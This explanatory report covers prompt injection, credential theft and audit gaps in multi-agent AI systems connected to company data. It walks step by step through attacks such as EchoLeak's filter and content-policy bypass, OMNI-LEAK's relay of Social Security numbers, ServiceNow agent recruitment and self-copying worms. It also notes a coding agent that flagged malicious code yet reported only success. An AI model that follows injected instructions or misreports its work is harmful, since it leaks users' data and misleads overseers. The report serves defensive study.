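# Prompt Injection, Credential Leakage and Audit Trails in Multi-Agent Systems with Access to Internal Data

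## How agents reach internal data, and why text can redirect them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that search the web, query a database or send mail. Organisations connect agents to their own mailboxes, documents and customer records so that an employee can, for example, ask for a draft reply to every open complaint. Larger jobs may go to a multi-agent system, in which several agents pass each other tasks or messages, or share memory. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task and delegates the parts.

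This access creates security problems that tend to occur together. Someone outside the organisation can write text that redirects an agent when the agent reads it, which is called prompt injection. Agents' credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system who is asking, can leak. After an incident, investigators need an audit trail, a protected record of who did what, on whose authority and with which data, but agents often leave too little information to reconstruct this. We start with prompt injection because it follows from how agents take in text.

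### One stream of text

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with their descriptions, some facts about the working environment, and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the user sees an answer.

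Suppose an agent has to answer a customer's complaint. It opens the customer's email, searches the company's files for the contract and looks up the order in a database. The prompt is now one continuous text containing the company's instructions, the employee's request, the email, the contract and the order record. The model chooses its next tool call based on all of this text, so what the customer wrote can affect what the agent does next.

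In a multi-agent system, the stream also holds whatever the other agents sent. Anthropic describes sub-agents that may each work through tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, to a lead agent. The lead agent does not see the web pages behind the summary, so a sentence that an outsider planted on one of those pages can reach it reworded by the sub-agent.

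Connecting a model to an outside system used to take custom code for each pairing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces much of that work. A product's maker publishes an MCP server offering its tools and data, and any agent with an MCP client can use them, as Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) explains. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and donated it about a year later to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which also announces a preview of tunnels from Claude to servers inside a company's private network. An agent's protections do not automatically extend to MCP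 tools. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

### Why the labels do not hold

The stream does carry labels. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role, with priority descending from system to developer, user and assistant. Developers train models to give more weight to the higher roles and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions, but this is only a learned tendency. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, describes the problem as a lack of "source-level separation", meaning that the model processes trusted and untrusted text together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out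 that role markers are themselves tokens, so outside text can imitate them.

A passage's style may affect which role a model assigns it more than its label does. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role label and trained the probe to tell which label was present. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only the labels' effect. Then they ran it on a short conversation about gardening. For passages the model had written as its own reasoning, the probe estimated an 85% probability that they were reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every label attributed them to the user. The probe's measurements also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make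 an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

Training does help. When the same researchers hid a plain fake command in a web page, it worked at most 2% of the time on all but one of the 2025 models they tried, and 26% of the time on the remaining one. But training has not produced a guarantee, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it can. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing in the architecture enforces a separation. The proof does not rule out other designs, and people are trying them. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), for instance, also holds that today's models have no built-in distinction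 between instructions and data, and it trains a model on text that uses typed blocks to separate the two.

### The name, and the comparison with SQL

Researchers noticed the weakness in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in 2022. Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May of that year and later made the report public in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The programmer Simon Willison made the term "prompt injection" widely known that September with *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which discussed examples in which a line inside a text for translation made the model abandon the translation. Willison (2025) has since credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who used it four months before he did.

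In those examples the attacker typed into the system directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never uses the system but places text in something an application will later read. The text can sit on a web page until a search retrieves it, or go straight to the target by email. The paper showed that the attack worked on Bing's GPT-4 chat, which followed instructions hidden from the human reader on a web page. The indirect form is the more serious one for an organisation, because anyone who writes to the organisation could be giving its agents instructions.

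Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's input, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, and have the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped that language models could have a similar separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

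In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a cure. A database handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may well do so. Filters, training and markings around the data are all attempts to add the missing distinction, and he thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

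Willison still says that the two attacks share an underlying problem, and he and David C hardly differ on the cause. The disagreement is about what to conclude from the analogy. Someone who takes it to mean that a complete fix exists will buy a filter and consider the problem solved. David C wants organisations to assume that some injections will succeed, to use ordinary software to limit what the agent can then do, and to give up the use case if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Designs such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from choosing actions, follow this approach.

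### The confused deputy

David C proposes replacing the comparison to SQL injection with an older one. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems architect Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

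A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority for them. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify which master's authority it was using for which file. He also observed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone granted the extra permission. The same can happen to an agent that only summarises mail. An injected instruction can spoil a summary, but once somebody adds a tool for sending mail, the same instruction can do far more damage.

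Hardy's remedy was to give each file a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names the file and authorises its use. The compiler would then write the user's output only with a capability the user had supplied. David C doubts that anything comparable works inside a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". In Tymshare's compiler, the file name that came from the user was at least identifiable, whereas an agent has to infer whom it is acting for from the wording of its prompt.

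### What a credential does

The authority that a deputy lends out takes the form of credentials, and these come in several kinds.

- A password is a secret that a person types to log in. Many services ask for a second proof as well, such as a code on a phone.
- An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to a service.
- An OAuth token is a credential that lets software act in a service within set limits, without the user's password. An employee who clicks "allow" so that an assistant may read a calendar has issued one.
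- A cloud role is an identity with a list of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a running program. The role an agent runs under is its execution role, and the provider supplies the program with temporary keys for it.

API keys and most OAuth tokens work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a *bearer token* as one that any party in possession of it can use. The service checks the string, not who sent it or how they got it. Software needs this to run unattended, but it also lets a thief use a stolen credential. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* warns that someone who steals an authorisation key can reach everything that the account behind it can reach. Keys may also end up in logs because they travel with requests. Such keys also obscure the identity of the end user, which is an audit problem even when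 no key has been stolen.

An attacker who can redirect an agent can make it reveal a credential and then use that credential from elsewhere, or can have the agent use the credential itself, in which case the service receives a valid request from a familiar identity. Giving agents separate identities and short-lived credentials limits the first attack more than the second. The oldest advice against both is least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is harder for agents than for phone apps because an app's developer knows in advance what the app will do, whereas an agent gets its task from the user in ordinary language and may need different permissions halfway through.

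### Three conditions, and a count

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a test that requires no knowledge of the model. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, is exposed to content that an outsider can write, and can communicate outward. Sending data to a place its owner did not approve is called exfiltration. An agent can do this by email or through any web request, because the web address can contain data. Loading an image or showing a link for the user to click also works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but allowed a routine network test that could carry secrets out.

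Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts. EchoLeak, through which one email could draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, also fits the pattern. Vendors mostly responded by blocking the route through which data could leave. His test covers only theft, but an injected agent that can delete records or approve payments can do harm without sending any data out.

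The conditions also let us count an attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can influence a system or take data from it. Suppose one agent has three tools: a mailbox it can read and send from, a search over the company's files, and a web browser. Outside text can arrive through all three, since the files include suppliers' contracts and applicants' CVs. Data can leave by mail, by web request, or through a link or image in the agent's answer. Now suppose there are four agents, each with the same three tools. They all read and write a shared memory, and any two can message each other, but only the orchestrator answers the user.

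| Path | One agent | Four agents | New with several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In: email | 1 | 4 | no |
| In: company files with outside authors | 1 | 4 | no |
| In: web pages | 1 | 4 | no |
| Relay: messages from another agent | 0 | 12 | yes |
| Relay: reads from shared memory | 0 | 4 | yes |
| Out: email | 1 | 4 | no |
| Out: web requests | 1 | 4 | no |
| Out: links and images in the answer | 1 | 1 | no |

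Going from one agent to four raises the number of entrances from outside from 3 to 12, in proportion to the number of agents. The number of paths by which text can reach a model's prompt rises from 3 to 28, including 16 relays, all of them new. Message paths grow faster than the number of agents because n agents have n × (n − 1) of them. Ten agents would have 90 message paths and 30 tools.

Pairing each entrance with each exit gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible routes for the single agent and 12 × 9 = 108 for the four agents. In 27 of the 108, text comes in and data goes out through the same agent. The other 81 exist only because agents exchange messages or share a memory. The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed on any route. It also leaves out the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply, which are another kind of outside text in the prompt.

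A note planted in shared memory can affect later tasks, whereas a message matters only while its task runs. The count does not capture this difference. Greshake and colleagues foresaw in 2023 that one application might write an injection into a memory that others read. A flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app later showed that an injection can persist in memory even with a single assistant. Text from an untrusted document or website got into the app's stored memories, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server.

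Most organisations would give each agent different tools. For example, one agent might browse the web, another query the customer database and a third send mail, with an orchestrator that has no outside connections. No single agent meets Willison's three conditions. The browsing agent has no private data, the database agent reads nothing from the web, and the mail agent only sends what it receives. Once the agents exchange messages, the system as a whole meets all three, even though a security review of each agent separately would have passed them all.

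## EchoLeak: one email that could draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's office programs, met all three of Willison's conditions by itself. It read an employee's mail and files, any outsider could write to that employee, and its answers could carry data out even though it couldn't send email. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an attacker could steal internal data this way with one email. The group named the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

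Aim Labs called EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the victim did not have to click on anything or even open the email, although the attack worked only if the victim kept using Copilot.

### From the inbox to an outside server

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that when an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's prompt. Any email that arrives in the mailbox, even from a stranger, becomes part of this searchable material. Microsoft had a classifier meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model, but Aim Labs' email got past it because the text read like instructions to the employee, which are common in office mail.

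The email then had no effect until the employee asked a question that made the search retrieve it. The question could be ordinary, because Aim Labs had arranged the email so that questions on a range of subjects would retrieve it, and in its demonstration they did. Copilot did not separate outside mail from the company's own documents at this stage, so both went into the same prompt.

The model then followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive material from the rest of its context. Aim Labs calls this an *LLM scope violation*, meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares it to a user with few privileges running a Unix program that has its owner's greater privileges, much like Hardy's compiler. Anything in the model's context could leak: the chat history, the documents the search had fetched, and details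 loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The loss therefore depended on what the employee was working on. Someone who had asked about a planned takeover would have exposed the takeover papers, probably a much greater loss than if they had asked about the holiday rota.

The data had to leave through Copilot's answer. The model could write a link to the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers before the employee saw them. But Markdown, the formatting language of those answers, has several ways to write a link, and the removal code did not recognise all of them.

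Stealing data through a link still required the employee to click it. An image required no click, because a browser loads images as soon as it displays them, and the removal code had the same gap for images. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, but several Microsoft services were, so the researchers searched for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that needed no action from the employee. The browser contacted the Microsoft service, as the policy allowed, and the service passed the data to the attacker.

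Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer. The email could also stop Copilot from naming it as a source, so the employee would have seen nothing that pointed back to it. An investigator might have checked Copilot's audit log next, but that log also had a gap that year.

### The repair

Microsoft completed its patch in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a study of the public record, that Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

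Microsoft said publicly that nobody had exploited the flaw, SC Media reported. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none either. He also thinks no setting available to customers' administrators could have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. This is too strong, since Aim Labs only demonstrated the theft, and researchers had already demonstrated thefts from other assistants. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious resource or could extract only very restricted data, while EchoLeak had neither limit.

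### Why the exit is easier to guard than the entrance

The classifier on incoming text failed, and so did both checks on outgoing addresses. The classifier failed in a different way from the address checks, and the prospects for repairing the two approaches also differ.

The classifier failed because the email's wording did not reliably distinguish it from ordinary mail. Training it on that email would not reliably stop the next one, because an attacker can change the subject, tone or language. Ravia notes that good training collections of real injections are scarce. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, since an attacker needs only one to get through. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that nobody solves this kind of problem once and moves on. Models have become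 much more resistant. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models, though Willison (2026) is not yet ready to call the problem solved.

The outbound checks failed because of a missed notation and a forwarding service that should not have been reachable. An engineer can correct these ordinary software mistakes, test the correction and expect it to hold, because a program can compare a web address with a list exactly, however persuasive the email was. The check also still works after an injection has succeeded, which is when it matters most.

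Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences with the steps of the attack. They expect four of them to stop the final theft: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that loads only approved media, and human review of outside content. They expect the other four to fail at that point:

- labelling outside text in the prompt
- using only internal sources by default
- restricting the format of answers
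- monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data and web addresses

The paper includes no experiments, so its conclusions are inferred from the published attack, and one entry is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. Elsewhere, the paper states that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems right, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot redirect the model.

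Ravia draws a different lesson and recommends detectors built specifically for scope violations, a kind of product Aim itself developed. His precedent is the *stack canary*, a value a program places in memory and checks for damage, which made one narrow class of attack very difficult. The comparison is imperfect because a canary check tests a value in memory exactly, whereas a detector has to interpret prose to decide whether an email is an attempt to get data outside its scope.

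A list of permitted addresses needs upkeep, though. In September 2025, Willison (2025) described ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce agents. Salesforce had such a list, but one domain on it had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales leads on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and then added a mechanism to stop its agent from producing links to untrusted addresses. A list can also be too broad. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, warns against permitting a cloud provider's entire domain, because an attacker may be able to host a server under it.

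Data may also leave through a channel that defenders overlooked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had a path to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through that path.

Even a perfect outbound check limits what an assistant can do. An assistant that cannot display outside images or links cannot show a supplier's diagram or send the employee to a web page it cites. If it cannot contact the web, it cannot do research there. Keeping outside mail away from internal documents may be more limiting, since questions about a contract are often about what the customer has just written. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot could then miss relevant information. Asking an employee to approve each outgoing request preserves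 these functions but takes the employee's time and attention. If the agent's job is to answer customers' email, its owner cannot block outgoing email. Blocking outbound channels also prevents only data theft, not the other harm an injected agent can do.

### Other products, the same weakness

Two months after the EchoLeak disclosure, the security company Zenity presented AgentFlayer at the Black Hat conference. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes it as a set of zero-click attacks on agents from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, some of which persisted in an agent's memory. The same month, the OECD's AI incident monitor recorded a demonstration in which one document drew data from a Google Drive account linked to ChatGPT (*ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, 2025). Zenity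 has since published its own findings on Agentforce as SalesBleed (2026).

In July 2026 four research teams disclosed attacks on agents within about ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). One attack poisoned an agent's memory. In another, Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could forge the click that starts a built-in task in Claude for Chrome, making Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The flaw survived eight updates, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*. The extension never checked whether a click was real, so the attacker didn't need to persuade the model of anything.

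Later that month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that a single phishing link could have led to malicious agents being created in ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck, Zenity also showed that summer that an email could hijack five AI browsers. In Claude's case, the attack defeated the mode that asks the user's permission before acting. Zenity's Stav Cohen advises people to assume the agent will be hijacked and to remove any access it does not need.

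### What real attackers have tried

Researchers staged all of these attacks. Most evidence of what other people attempt comes from the public web, where anyone can look for planted instructions. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each passage, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, business promotion, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an agent delete the user's files.

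Google found little sophistication and no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. But it found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 archive, and it expects both scale and sophistication to grow. The archive omits most social media and does not cover private mailboxes, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive.

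Forcepoint, another security company, was more alarmed that same month. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, presents ten injections from live websites and concludes that attackers are actively using the method. One contained instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, another for deleting files, and a third for revealing a secret key. Sewani names no victim and reports no completed payment or theft. Some of the injections look more like jokes or experiments than crime. One was a request for a poem about corn, and the one about the secret key also included the word "flag", the usual term for the prize in a hacking exercise.

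Sewani also sees the reuse of similar text across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but a larger study suggests that much of it is copying by site owners. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly from October 2025, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, and the most common template was only an instruction for the reader's AI to return random numbers. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections. Thousands were defensive, meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots. Only 13 were designed to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the model's standing instructions.

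To test whether such text works, the same researchers gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. Small models that received plain text followed the injection in 8% of runs, the highest rate of any group. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools or private files, so these rates measure how often a planted sentence changed a summary. An agent with a mailbox and a payment account might resist just as often, but each failure could do far more harm.

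## Injected instructions that pass from one agent to another

In EchoLeak, a single assistant had all the access the attack needed. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which one agent read the database and another sent email. One planted text could still leak private data, because the agents passed its instructions to each other.

### A question about Mark's department

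The system used three agents to answer questions about a company's staff. An SQL agent turned plain-English questions into database queries. A notification agent wrote and sent emails. An orchestrator dealt with the user and was the only agent with any information about the whole system.

The database had two tables. The public one listed employees and their departments, and anyone could ask about it. The private one held Social Security numbers, and the SQL agent could query it only when the user had the right to see it. For everyone else, the agent could not even detect that the private table existed, so an attacker without that right would gain nothing by typing instructions into the system.

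But the attacker could get text into the public table. The paper leaves open how, and suggests a junior employee who may add records, or a customer whose complaint the company files automatically. In the experiment the text sat in a field for department names. The theft then went as follows:

1. An employee with access to both tables asks which department Mark works in.
2. The SQL agent reads the planted text and follows it, fetching the Social Security numbers from the private table.
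3. Its answer to the orchestrator contains the numbers and an instruction to send them to an outside address.
4. The orchestrator gives the notification agent that job.
5. The notification agent emails the numbers to the attacker.

No agent exceeded its permissions. The SQL agent ran a query in the session of someone entitled to the result, and the notification agent was designed to send whatever the orchestrator gave it. The access rule checked whether the logged-in employee could read the private table, and she could. It did not check who had originated the query or where the numbers went afterwards. This is the confused deputy problem that Hardy described, here spread over three programs.

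A rule that prevented the theft would have to depend on what the agent had already read. For example, the SQL agent could lose access to the private table for the rest of a task once it had read a field in another table that unprivileged people can write to. But it would then also fail on legitimate questions that need both tables.

### How often it worked

Naik and colleagues wrote ten injections, each in two versions, one that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that did not. They tested every version with each of five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs on each of five models from 2025. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

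| Model used for all agents | Questions per theft, layout known | Questions per theft, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | one theft in 1,500 runs | no thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no thefts | no thefts |

The ranges cover the three database sizes. Two of the values differ between the paper's tables. The 9 for GPT-4.1 mini appears as 13 elsewhere, and one of the 17s for Gemini appears as 33.

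The researchers warn that even one theft in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day, and that every question comes from someone with access to the private table and involves the poisoned record, so the real interval would probably be longer. But the attacker has to plant the text only once, and each later question is another chance for it to work. Employees might notice that something was wrong, because GPT-4.1 answered 62% to 78% of the ordinary questions correctly with an injection in the database, compared with 92% to 100% without one.

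Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the injections as suspicious. But with Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the other agents, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions, almost as often as with GPT-4.1 mini throughout. The SQL agent had reworded the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude could not recognise it as an attack. With GPT-4.1 mini as the orchestrator and Claude running the other agents, the system did not leak in four of six settings, and at worst leaked once in 84 questions. The choice of model seems to matter most for the agent that reads the outside text first, so an organisation that runs its specialist agents on a weaker model to save money would weaken the system there.

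The evidence is mixed on whether a team of agents is more vulnerable than a single agent. To test an SQL agent without a notification agent, the researchers changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. When the attacker did not know the layout, GPT-4.1 alone copied the data once in 167 to 250 questions. With an orchestrator, it did so once in 42 to 63. Gemini became slightly harder to attack with an orchestrator.

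Claude's clean record also depended on the attacker's goal. When the attacker knew the layout, Claude alone copied the data once in every 10 to 15 questions. The researchers suspect that its training against phishing made it wary specifically of unfamiliar email addresses. A test of one agent against one kind of theft is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

### Recruiting a colleague in ServiceNow

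In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described a similar relay in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. Now Assist agents read and process internal requests such as IT support tickets. They can get help from each other even if nobody has put them in a workflow together. When a task requires an ability that one agent lacks, a background component searches for another agent that has it.

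Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's research, traced this to three defaults: both language models that customers could choose supported the search, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each published agent was "discoverable" by its teammates. He writes that most users and even administrators do not realise that the components behind the search exist.

Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout his tests. One agent read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and placed an injection in that user's ticket. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, it recruited the second, which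 copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights or to send out records by email.

The first agent had fewer tools than the second but the same rights in that session. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. The person who wrote the ticket had almost no rights. The confidential text only moved from one ticket to another and never left the platform, so a check on outgoing links and addresses, which would have stopped EchoLeak, would not have caught it.

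ServiceNow told Costello that these behaviours were intended, and updated its documentation. Costello did not really dispute this, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. Each setting does work as ServiceNow designed it. But customers get all three by default, and have to find out about the combination before they can change it.

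AppOmni advised customers to:

- run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action
- leave off an override that makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if one of them is
- put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs
- monitor agents for actions that depart from the original request

Supervised mode probably matters most, since Costello found that the attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision. It relies on an administrator noticing that categorising one ticket should not involve copying another. Separating agents into teams limits which tools an injection can reach but does not stop the injection. AppOmni has a commercial interest in monitoring, since it launched a product on 19 November, the same month as the disclosure, that monitors Now Assist agents (AppOmni, 2025).

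### Earlier experiments

Researchers had passed injections between agents since 2024, using models that are now old. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, a worm designed to spread between different people's email assistants. The assistants replied to mail automatically, and they stored every email so they could look up earlier ones for context. An email containing the injection stayed in this store until a new message made the assistant retrieve it. The model then wrote a reply containing personal details from other stored emails and a copy of the injection, which entered the recipient's store.

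The researchers tested this on an assistant they had written, with 50 real emails from one author's account. How fast the worm spread depended on how many emails the assistant retrieved each time. When it retrieved 5 to 15, Google's Gemini Pro always copied the injection, but the search found the poisoned email for only 5% to 10% of incoming messages. When it retrieved 35 to 50, the search usually found the poisoned email, but Gemini copied the injection and leaked data at most 30% of the time. When it retrieved between 15 and 35, the worm reached a new assistant once in every two to five emails.

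A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this shows such a worm is feasible but does not document one spreading through public email. *AgentWorm* (2026) has since demonstrated self-copying injections on OpenClaw, an agent platform in real-world use.

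In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied injections that copy themselves between agents in a single multi-agent system. The agents worked in a chain, starting with one that read an outside document. To steal data, the injection had to redirect at least three agents: the reader, one with access to the data, and one that could write code to send the data out. When each agent received only part of the message history, self-copying injections succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history, and injections that did not copy themselves struggled to get past the second agent. With a shared history and more than three agents, however, non-copying injections did slightly better at data theft, probably because copying gave each agent one more thing to get right.

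GPT-4o, the stronger model, ignored more injections than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but when an injection worked, GPT-4o carried out the instructions more accurately.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrates an attack that requires no copying. The paper tests AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Agents in these systems exchange status reports as well as content, so that the orchestrator can try something else when a step fails. The attacker's web page contained text disguised as a status report. The agent that read the page passed the report to the orchestrator, which then had another agent run the attacker's code.

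The attack worked in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models, depending on the orchestrator, while standard injections worked in at most 1%. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of attempts when the instructions came through the planted web page. In several runs the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings in it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run.

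These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The design weakness is less outdated. Making each agent refuse harmful requests does not help much if the request reaches it as a routine report from another agent.

### How the outside origin gets lost

In OMNI-LEAK, the attack began with text that an outsider had entered in a database field. The SQL agent returned this text as part of its findings, and the orchestrator passed it to the notification agent as an ordinary job. Because the notification agent normally gets its jobs from the orchestrator, nobody needed to trick it. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's requests until they look like trusted output from trusted agents.

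The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term *provenance loss* for cases where later parts of a system may still read the same words but can no longer determine whether they came from outside data, a model's own inference or an authorised policy. Checking the wording afterwards does not recover that information.

*LaunderBench* (2026) measured how handoffs lose information about a source's reliability, using factual claims, which are easier to score than instructions. Asked directly, GPT-4o correctly judged 97 of 100 claims with weak sources. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's judgement of the source to the summary reduced that number to 3.

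*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found the same pattern with deliberate poisoning. It tested a memory that gives less weight to less trusted sources. A false statement from the web did not change the memory's answer, but the same statement changed it every time when it arrived through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. When the statement kept its original low trust rating as it passed through the tool, the attack failed every time. The paper leaves building a system that tracks ratings through every tool to future work. The protection also made the memory reject a true correction that came from a low-trust source.

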